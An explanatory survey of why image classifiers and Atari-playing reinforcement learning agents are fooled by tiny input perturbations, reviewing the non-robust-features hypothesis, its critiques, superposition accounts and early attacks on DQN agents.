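# Non-robust features in deep reinforcement learning policies and in image classifiers

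## Agents, small input changes and the meaning of "non-robust feature"

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a label. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network controls an agent by choosing one action after another, for instance in a video game, and training adjusts the network so that its actions earn more reward. Anyone who knows the internal weights of either kind of network can compute a change to its input, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the classifier mislabel the picture or the agent play badly. In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) altered a photograph of an ostrich in this way, and a leading classifier of the time labelled the altered versions "safe", "shoe shop" and "vacuum".

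Researchers disagree about why this happens. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave an influential answer for classifiers. They traced the weakness to *non-robust features*, patterns in the data that are "highly predictive, yet brittle". On this account, a network learns these patterns because training rewards correct labels and the patterns help predict them. People do not use these patterns, and a tiny change to an image can make them indicate the wrong label. Several later studies extend the explanation to agents. It is hard to tell whether the extension works, partly because agents act over time and partly because researchers use the word "feature" to mean several different things.

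### Pong as a decision process

Most of the experiments on agents use games for the Atari 2600, a late-1970s console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave researchers a common software interface to hundreds of these games and became the field's standard benchmark. Pong is the easiest game to follow. The agent moves a paddle on the right of the screen, and the computer moves one on the left. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the computer's paddle and loses one when the ball gets past its own.

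The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward. At every step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which in Pong is zero at most steps. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

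A single screenshot of Pong is not a state in this sense, because it shows where the ball is but not where it is going. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to play directly from the screen and dealt with this problem by feeding it the last four frames at once. They converted each colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels to greyscale, then shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84. The network's input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values. In the common set-up used in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the agent chooses an action every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so the four images cover 16 frames of play, or about a quarter of a second.

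The network outputs one number for each available action. The full set has 18 actions because the joystick has nine positions and the player can either press the "fire" button or not in each (Farebrother and Castro, 2024, *CALE*). Many games need fewer; Pong, for example, has six in current software (Farama Foundation, *Pong*).

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent gets from what it observes to an action. The quantity that a good policy makes large is the *return*, the total reward from now to the end of the game, with later rewards usually counting for less:

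$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.99, a point that the agent wins 50 decisions from now adds about 0.61 to the current return. Researchers train agents on this discounted sum, but they normally report the undiscounted game score, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

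The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The network estimates the Q-value of each action, and the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. If the ball is dropping towards the lower right corner, a well-trained network might estimate Q-values of 0.6 for moving down and −0.5 for moving up, so the paddle moves down. Under the Bellman equation, the Q-value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Training adjusts the network's estimates to bring them closer to satisfying this equation.

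A classifier learns from correctly labeled images, but the agent is never told which action was right. It learns only from the score, and according to Mnih and colleagues, an action may not affect the score until thousands of steps later. The agent's actions also determine which frames it sees next.

### Perturbations and how to compute them

A *perturbation* is a small change that someone adds to the network's input. In the Atari experiments, it changes only the input the network receives and leaves the game itself, including the ball's position, unchanged.

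"Small" needs a measure, and the measure is a norm, a way of boiling 28,224 separate changes down to one number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the ones in common use. The L0 norm counts how many values changed. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Chen and colleagues add the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The choice matters a good deal, as two changes to an Atari input show (brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and 1/255 is the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record):

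| Norm | Every value shifts by 1/255 | One value goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 28,224 | 1 |
| L1 | 110.7 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.66 | 1 |
| L∞ | 0.004 | 1 |

Changing every value slightly is a smaller change than adding the single white dot when measured by L2 or L∞, but a much larger one by L0 or L1. No person would see the change to every value, though they might well spot the dot. Carlini and Wagner say that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

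*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple argument for why changing each input value by as little as 1/255 can matter. A linear model multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. If each value shifts by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every shift raises the total, which rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Random shifts mostly cancel. If the weights are all the same size, random shifts of ±ε to an Atari input typically move the total by about 168ε*m*, while the chosen shifts move it by 28,224ε*m*. This is why experiments compare a computed perturbation with random noise of equal size.

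Real networks are not simple weighted sums, and the evidence is mixed on how well the argument applies to them. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an image to its altered version and found that the network's raw score for the wrong label rose almost linearly. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the two images lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the harmful direction than along a random one. Both findings can be true, since a line with many slight bends may still be nearly straight. The argument explains well why tiny changes add up, but it is a poor guide to a deep network's behavior as a whole.

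Three methods of computing perturbations recur in the experiments on agents.

- The *fast gradient sign method*, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. The gradient gives, for each input value, the direction in which a slight change would most damage the network's support for its preferred output, and the method shifts every value by ε in that direction. It is cheap, and it makes no attempt to find the smallest change that would do.
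- The *Carlini-Wagner method* searches for the smallest change that alters the output. For an agent, the search minimises ‖δ‖² + *c*·*f*, where δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ its L2 norm and *f* the lead that the original action still has over its best rival. Once a rival overtakes, *f* is zero and only the size of δ counts. The method tries different values of the constant *c* and keeps the smallest one that works. It can get stuck, so "smallest" means the smallest that the search found.
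- The *elastic-net method* of Chen and colleagues adds an L1 penalty to the same search. At each round, any pixel whose change is below a threshold goes back to its original value, and larger changes shrink by the threshold. The perturbations that survive are sparser, with fewer altered pixels.

All of them require access to the network's weights, but a perturbation may *transfer*, meaning that it also works on a separately trained network. The same calculations are also used for defence. *Adversarial training* penalises a network for changing its output under worst-case small perturbations, while *standard training* has no such penalty. The most important version of adversarial training for Atari agents is SA-DDQN.

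### Sensitivity, non-robust features and shortcuts

A network is *sensitive* at some input if a small change flips its output. For an agent, this can be harmless. Suppose the ball in Pong has just left the agent's paddle. The agent has plenty of time, so moving up and moving down are about equally good, and the network may give them Q-values of 0.412 and 0.411. Almost any small change to the input will reverse their order, but the agent will do just as well.

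Korkmaz (2022) recognized this difficulty in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* and defined sensitivity by its effect on expected return. A small step along a *high-sensitivity direction* in input space sharply reduces the expected return, while a random step of equal size leaves it about the same. This is a clear improvement on counting flipped actions, but it defines only sensitivity and doesn't specify what the direction consists of.

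A *non-robust feature* must be sensitive and must also predict the right output on ordinary, unaltered data. Goodfellow and colleagues provide a small case. They trained about the simplest classifier there is, a weighted sum of pixels, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. They then shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range, up or down according to the sign of its weight. People can still read digits after a change of that size, yet the classifier's error rose to 99%. That figure is telling. Had the change merely drowned the classifier's information in noise, it would have fallen back to guessing and been wrong about half the time. The pattern that it relied on still carried information, now pointing the wrong way. Nor does the pattern of weight signs look to a human eye as if it had anything to do with 3s and 7s. (The section on the image experiments gives the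 formal definition.)

Sensitivity can exist without any such feature. A network might have separate weights for each pixel and be trained on a game whose screen has a wide border that stays black, at value zero, throughout training. The border weights are only ever multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the output, and plain gradient training leaves them at their random starting values. If someone then very slightly brightens thousands of border pixels whose weights happen to favour some other action, the shifts add up and the action may flip, even though the border never predicted anything. Atari networks apply the same small filters all over the screen, so the problem would not take quite this form in them, but the logic is general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that work without adding or removing any feature of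 the data, and instead exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights.

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts success during training but stops doing so when the environment changes. It need not be fragile or hard to see. Machado and colleagues describe an example from the original Atari benchmark. Each game began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result, so an agent could score highly by memorising a good sequence of actions. Their remedy, "sticky actions", makes the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action instead of executing the new one, so a memorised sequence soon falls out of step with the game. An agent that only replays a sequence ignores the screen, so it would count as perfectly robust by every measure of sensitivity to pixel changes. An agent that does use the screen could do something similar by tying its moves to any visible sign of how far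 the game has progressed, even a large and obvious one.

The literature on agents often conflates these ideas. Korkmaz (2022) infers non-robust features from the finding that high-sensitivity directions recur across states and games, and presents this as support for a hypothesis. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) goes further and asserts that moving along such directions "will uncover the non-robust features learnt by the reinforcement learning policy". Its method collects gradients from the states an agent visits and extracts the direction they have most in common. The calculation does not check whether that direction predicts anything on unaltered frames.

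That check separates the two claims. An experiment that perturbs an agent's input and records flipped actions or lost points establishes sensitivity, possibly serious, but the black border would pass the same test. To establish a non-robust feature, an experimenter must also show that the pattern carries useful information when the input is unperturbed. For a classifier, usefulness can be measured against the labels. An agent has no labels, so the pattern would have to predict something like the return, or which action leads to more of it. Any study that claims to have found non-robust features in agents should report such a measurement.

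## The experiments on image classifiers and the dispute over them

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the patterns behind adversarial perturbations help classify ordinary images. They altered photographs very slightly, gave them wrong labels, and trained new networks only on these images. When tested on ordinary photographs with the right labels, the networks did far better than chance. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, so the dispute is mostly about what the result means.

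### The definitions and a worked example

The definitions cover a task with two classes, whose labels *y* are +1 and −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, for instance a score for how furry the animal looks. Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature so that it averages 0 over the data and has a variance of 1. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

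$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\ \ge\ \rho$$

It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above 0, if the agreement survives the worst perturbation δ in an allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\ y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above 0 but does not meet the second for any γ of 0 or more. Its average agreement with the label is negative under the worst perturbations, as with the handwritten 3s and 7s.

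Ilyas and colleagues analyze two classes whose points follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best guess at the class of a point *x* is the sign of *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the measurements in *x* vary independently, this rule weights each one by its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose every image is described by two measurements. The first, *x*₁, averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, *x*₂, averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each mean lies two standard deviations from zero, so either measurement alone gives the right class 97.7% of the time. The best weights are 2/1 = 2 for *x*₁ and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for *x*₂, and the two measurements together give the right class 99.8% of the time.

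An attacker who can move each point by an L2 distance of 0.5 does best to move it almost entirely along *x*₂, which has the much larger weight. This lowers the classifier's score for the right class by 0.5 × √(2² + 20²) ≈ 10. That score averaged 8 before the attack, so accuracy falls to 23%.

| Classifier | Weight on *x*₁ | Weight on *x*₂ | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
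| Standard training | 2 | 20 | 99.8% | 23.4% |
| *x*₁ only | 2 | 0 | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| *x*₂ only | 0 | 20 | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training (λ = 10) | 1.68 | 1.46 | 98.5% | 93.4% |

After rescaling, both measurements have a usefulness of 0.89. Under attack, this falls to 0.67 for *x*₁ and −1.34 for *x*₂, so *x*₂ is a useful, non-robust feature. It is fragile only because the attacker's limit is a plain distance, and a distance of 0.5 is half a standard deviation of *x*₁ but five standard deviations of *x*₂. Ilyas and colleagues argue more generally that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one implicit in the data. They prove that, for a given total variance, vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

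The last row of the table uses their formula for adversarial training. The classifier still learns the true mean, but for small budgets it replaces the true covariance with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. At λ = 10, a value picked for illustration, the classifier treats the variance of *x*₂ as 0.137 instead of 0.01 and so gives it much less weight. It loses a little over one percentage point of ordinary accuracy and becomes far harder to attack.

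### Filtering a training set through a network

Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate robust from non-robust features in photographs, because these features are not separate measurements that a researcher could delete. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and with a restricted version of ImageNet, whose larger photographs they grouped into nine classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

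To build a *robust set*, they first trained a network adversarially and treated the activations in its last layer before the output as the features it uses. To convert an image of a frog, for example, they picked another training image at random, perhaps of a truck, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 small steps until its activations nearly matched the frog's. They added the result to the new set with the label "frog". Because the starting image was random, whatever remained of the truck could not help predict the label. For comparison, they built a *non-robust set* in the same way from a network with standard training. Its images mostly still look like the starting images.

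They then trained fresh networks on each set in the standard way and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Training | Accuracy | Under attack, L2 size 0.25 | Under attack, L2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ordinary images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

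The network in the third row was trained without any defence, yet it resisted many attacks that defeat an ordinary network, so its robustness must have come from the images. It is still much less robust than the adversarially trained network used to filter the images. Part of the gap comes from a mismatch between training and test images. A network trained on a version of the robust set generated starting from random noise had 62.5% accuracy under the weaker attack on new images built in the same way, but only 48.3% on ordinary images.

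### Training on labels that look wrong

In the relabelling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with a standard classifier. For each training image, they chose a target class and computed a small perturbation that made the classifier assign the image to that class. They then stored the altered image with the target class as its label. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had an L2 norm of at most 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per colour value if spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, so people still see the original object.

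They chose targets in two ways. In the *random set*, the target is unrelated to the original class. In the *fixed-rule set*, it is always the next class on the list, so every bird is labeled "cat" and every deer "dog". They then trained new networks on one of these sets and tested them on unaltered images with true labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
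| Random set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-rule set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret, because dogs account for 118 of the 203 categories that make up its nine classes. But a network could not have reached those figures just by learning the most common label, because the fixed-rule set contains no dog labelled "dog".

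Training on perturbed images with wrong labels can teach a network to classify real photographs correctly because the labels are wrong only about what people see in the images. A perturbation that makes one classifier label a bird "cat" may do so by adding patterns that also occur faintly in real photographs of cats. If so, a new network trained on these images learns to associate the patterns with the label "cat", and can then use them to classify real cats correctly.

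The two-measurement example shows that this can work even when the visible evidence is always wrong. Suppose we move every point 0.5 towards the opposite class and give it the opposite label. Among the points with the new label +1, *x*₁ now averages −1.95, which is misleading, but *x*₂ averages +0.30. A classifier fitted to these points gives *x*₁ a weight of −1.95 and *x*₂ a weight of 29.8. On ordinary points, *x*₁ usually counts towards the wrong class and *x*₂ towards the correct one. *x*₂ outweighs *x*₁ often enough that the classifier is right 72% of the time, even though every label it was trained on was wrong.

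As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the fixed-rule set with perturbations computed from an adversarially trained network. Networks trained on this version gave the true class for only 5.8% of ordinary test images and the class assigned by the rule for 65.5%. They had learned to call birds cats, for example, as one would expect if the perturbations contained no strong hidden pattern. Networks trained on the version with perturbations from a standard network gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the rule's class 16.2%.

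In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the work, with replies. Two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical but independently reproduced the relabelling experiment, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports another replication, with accuracy of 62.0% for the random set and 33.4% for the fixed-rule set. The basic finding is solid, but the experiment requires labels to swap. A later section discusses whether it could be run on an agent.

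### What the experiments support

Ilyas and colleagues' boldest claim from these results is that non-robust features belong to the data and are not quirks of one network. The relabelled sets are good evidence for this, since a pattern that existed only in the first network's weights would not help a second network classify untouched photographs. The same evidence supports their claim that such features alone are enough for a classifier to generalise to new images, though accuracy is much lower than with the whole image (43.7% against 95.3%).

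They also use the features to explain why perturbations transfer. If separately trained networks learn the same fragile patterns, a perturbation that manipulates those patterns will fool them all. To test this, they trained five network designs on a fixed-rule set built with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the set. The explanation predicts this correlation, though it was measured across only five designs.

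Finally, they claim that removing non-robust features makes a classifier more robust but usually lowers its accuracy, because those features helped it classify. The drop from 95.3% to 90.8% under adversarial training fits this. The tradeoff doesn't always occur, however. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a task in which adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier, while standard training finds an accurate but fragile one.

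### Leakage, copying and a loose definition

Goh's comment examined a weakness of the random set, which is that its perturbations can also carry information about robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels remove its connection with the label, but a perturbation towards "cat" can still raise it slightly, say from −1 to −0.9. Across thousands of images, that small change would teach a new network something about visible, robust features. Goh found that this leakage contributes a little to the result for the random set and found no sign of it in the fixed-rule set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the fixed-rule set partly for this reason. In that set, the robust features are strongly associated with the wrong label, and a small perturbation cannot reverse that association. The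 fixed-rule figures are therefore better evidence than the higher figures for the random set.

Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn to classify real images from another network's mistakes, or from that network's labels for an unrelated set of images. This raised a different worry, that the relabelling experiment may only show one network copying another. Engstrom and colleagues reply that a network of a different design cannot be copying weights, and that copying features is what they say happens. If a classifier calls a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green, a second network trained on this mistake will learn that green suggests frogs, which is true of the data. Their reply seems right, because copying can only help on new photographs if what the second network copies is informative about them.

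The formal definition is easier to attack. Goh pointed out that it admits "contaminated" features, which mix something useful and robust with something fragile and useless. An example based on the black border from the previous section is the sum of the robust measurement *x*₁ and 100 times the brightness of a border pixel that is always black in the data. The sum counts as useful because it equals *x*₁ on real images, and as non-robust because slightly brightening the pixel changes the sum's sign, although the border predicts nothing. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous, arguing that every dataset has non-robust features in this sense.

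Ilyas and colleagues concede the gap but say that their experiments rule such cases out. Their reply holds up, because if the perturbations in the fixed-rule set had only brightened borders, a new network trained on that set would have failed the test. It would have learned to rely on bright borders, which ordinary photographs lack, and on visible features attached to the wrong labels. The relabelling experiment sets a stricter criterion than the formulas it was meant to illustrate and is the better guide to what "non-robust feature" should mean.

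### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran's main objection is experimental. He built perturbations that fool one network and carry nothing another network can use. The usual method changes the image *x* so as to lower a network's loss for the target class *t*. Nakkiran also trained ten more networks on the same task and lowered the sum

$$L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i,x,y)\right]$$

where *f* is the network under attack, the *f*ᵢ are the ten others, and *y* is the true class. The perturbation must make *f* see the target while the others go on seeing the truth. He then tried the results on a freshly trained network that had played no part in the search, and repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them.

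| Perturbation | Fools the attacked network | Fools a fresh network | After relabelled training: true class | After relabelled training: rule's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual method, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fool the network they were made for but almost never fool a newly trained one. A network trained on the perturbed images learns only to assign the shifted labels to the visible objects. These adversarial examples are "bugs", or faults of one particular network, and many of them exist alongside the ones that Ilyas and colleagues found.

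Nakkiran also made a dataset with no fragile direction. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost any test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

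Engstrom and colleagues accept all this. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so repairing bugs would not be enough to make classifiers robust. They add that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between transfer and useful features, since classifiers also learn nothing from the perturbations that don't transfer. The two sides agree on the central question more than their titles suggest, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* overstates the position that Engstrom and colleagues defend.

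Engstrom and colleagues stress that networks trained on the fixed-rule set follow the hidden patterns more than the visible ones, citing the 43.7% and 16.2% above. This part of their reply is less secure, because Nakkiran's replication with the usual L∞ perturbations reversed the order, with 23.7% for the true class and 40.4% for the rule's class. The two experiments differ in network, norm and perturbation size, among other things. Networks can use the hidden patterns in both, but whether they rely on them more than on the visible ones evidently depends on the setup.

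### Do the features help with anything except labels?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a real feature should both predict labels and help networks that learn in other ways. Predicting labels is not enough, because a meaningless mark stamped on every picture of a cat would also predict "cat".

Li and colleagues trained networks on robust and non-robust datasets of the kind described above, using ordinary supervised learning and three methods that need no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Li and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to the representations each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches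 with ordinary images.

On CIFAR-10, the robust set kept at least 0.79 of the normal accuracy under all four methods. The non-robust set fell to 0.43 with contrastive learning and to 0.31 with the worst method. Similarly, perturbations transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network of the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", useful only under the kind of training that produced them.

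The evidence from Li and colleagues is good, but it does not refute Ilyas and colleagues, whose definition refers only to the label. A pattern that helps to classify photographs the network has never seen is a real regularity in those photographs, whether or not it helps to fill in missing patches. The comparison with a stamped mark is not quite fair, because no marks were added to the CIFAR-10 test images. Li and colleagues do show that the fragile patterns a network learns depend heavily on what it is trained to do. This matters for agents because learning Q-values from a game score is yet another objective.

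Li and colleagues also criticize the robust sets. Ilyas and colleagues had measured robustness with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back within the permitted distance after each. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a more reliable combination of attacks, and allowed changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. A supervised network trained on one robust set classified 3.5% of images correctly under this attack, and the worst of the four methods got 0.2%. They infer that the data cannot be the only source of the weakness, and that robust features alone do not make a network robust. The first conclusion follows, and Engstrom and colleagues had already reached it. The second depends on the networks having learned robust features from the robust set, which later work calls into question.

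### Superposition

A more recent explanation is based on how networks represent concepts. Researchers who study this often assume that a layer represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. A layer with 500 units can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another. If most concepts are absent from most images, however, the layer can represent many more concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles, which is called *superposition*. In this literature, a "feature" is a concept that the network represents, rather than a function of the image that agrees with the label.

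Overlap causes interference. If the image activates concept *i* with strength *a*ᵢ along the direction **v**ᵢ, and each direction has length 1, the layer's reading for concept *j* is

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(\mathbf v_i\cdot\mathbf v_j)$$

On ordinary images most of the *a*ᵢ are zero, so the sum stays small. But an attacker can slightly raise many concepts at once. If 100 unrelated concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the reading for "cat" by 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about many tiny pixel changes.

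Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on very small networks that compress 100 inputs into 20 units and try to reconstruct them. Making the inputs rarer increased the networks' use of superposition. Vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged concepts in opposite pairs. When they trained the networks adversarially, superposition fell, and concepts interfered with each other about half as much on average.

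To study superposition in real image classifiers, Gorton and Lewis took versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. They fitted each with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few concepts at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust classifiers more accurately, which suggests that those classifiers have less superposition. But nobody knows how to change the amount of superposition in a real classifier directly, so Gorton and Lewis could not test whether it causes vulnerability to attacks there. They acknowledge this limit but say superposition may still be the main cause.

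Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more modest claim and support it with more precise evidence. They designed a task in which each input number is evidence for one known class and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A network had to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. Because the rule is known exactly, they could check that a perturbation had not changed the correct answer. They derived the best possible perturbation from the overlaps between classes, and a standard attack found perturbations that closely matched it. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, while random perturbations scored about 0. The rate at which attacks transferred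 between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of the classes became more similar. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, and they present their explanation as an addition to that of Ilyas and colleagues.

Superposition alone has trouble explaining the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful concepts, and that a new network learns from those. But if a perturbation only exploits the way one network overlaps its concepts, a network that overlaps them differently should learn nothing from it that applies to ordinary photographs. The explanation works only if networks overlap their concepts in similar ways, presumably because they train on similar data, which would make the data part of the cause too. *Why Does Robustness Reduce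 Superposition?* (2026) combines the superposition and non-robust-feature accounts. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less need to overlap them. In its experiments, adversarially trained models dropped more features than standard ones, and the dropped features had more interference on average.

### Sorting adversarial examples into two kinds

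*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* offers a way to measure how common it is for adversarial examples to manipulate patterns in the data and how common it is for them to exploit faults of one network, based on how much their perturbations affect other networks. For each network under attack, the researchers trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. They measured how much a perturbation changed this average using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities, then divided by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A score of 1 means that altering an image of a bird changes the average output as much as replacing it with an image of a cat typically would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation barely affects the other networks and is a bug of the network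 under attack.

They applied this to networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.10, for each of three kinds of training. Perturbation sizes are in the L∞ norm.

| Size of attack | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
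| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

With standard training, most of the successful attacks at the smallest size are bugs, but practically none are at 8/255, a common size in research. Bugs evidently require smaller changes to an image, but when larger changes are allowed, attacks manipulate patterns in the data instead. The high shares in the last column are shares of successful attacks only, and far fewer attacks succeed against an adversarially trained network. At 5/255, it still classified 78.8% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the standard network.

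Sharpness-aware training searches for weights at which small changes to the weights do little harm. It removes many of the bugs, but the average L2 change needed to manipulate data features stays at 0.38, the same as for standard training, while adversarial training raises it to 1.61. This suggests that some researchers were wrong to think that sharpness-aware training makes networks learn more robust features. It is also a good reason to think that the two weaknesses are distinct, since the training reduces one without reducing the other.

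The measure also bears on Li and colleagues' criticism of robust sets. If networks trained on a robust set failed because of bugs, successful attacks on them should score low. At 8/255, where such a network classified only 2.0% of images correctly and an adversarially trained one 61.6%, fewer than one in ten of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. The researchers then used the network as a filter to build another training set, and its images looked like those of a non-robust set. The network had gone back to fragile patterns even though it was trained on a robust set. A robust set does not seem to force a network to use robust features, so the network's failure is little evidence of what robust features could do.

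All of this assumes that a perturbation that transfers between networks uses features of the data. To check this at one extreme, the researchers used Nakkiran's method to make perturbations that do not transfer, then trained new networks on the perturbed images with the wrong labels. Accuracy on ordinary images was no better than guessing, at 11.3% when the wrong labels were random and 7.8% when they followed the fixed rule. The researchers also transformed the perturbed images with the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false class 95% of the time, but the non-transferring ones reverted to the true class 86% of the time.

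These checks show that perturbations which fail to transfer carry little or no useful information, but not that perturbations which do transfer carry useful information. Five networks of the same design, trained on the same images, could share a fault, for example because they pack concepts in similar ways. A perturbation that exploited such a fault would be counted as a data feature. To find out whether the perturbations carry useful information, one can train a new network on them and test it on ordinary images, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

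## Early attacks on Atari agents and training against them

The early evidence about agents comes from attacks rather than from experiments like the relabelling one. Researchers perturbed a trained agent's input, recorded how far its score fell, and checked whether the same perturbation also reduced the performance of separately trained agents. They then tried to train agents to withstand perturbations, and the scores of those agents are at least as relevant to the question of non-robust features as the attacks are.

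### The attacks of 2017

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents in Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. Some agents were deep Q-networks (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced. Others were trained with TRPO or A3C, two algorithms that adjust the probability of each action directly. All had the same network design. For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best.

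Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to push each agent's network away from its highest-ranked action. In many cases, changing each input value by 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. That change is about a quarter of 1/255, the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, so saving the altered screen in that format would undo the attack. DQN agents were the most fragile, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

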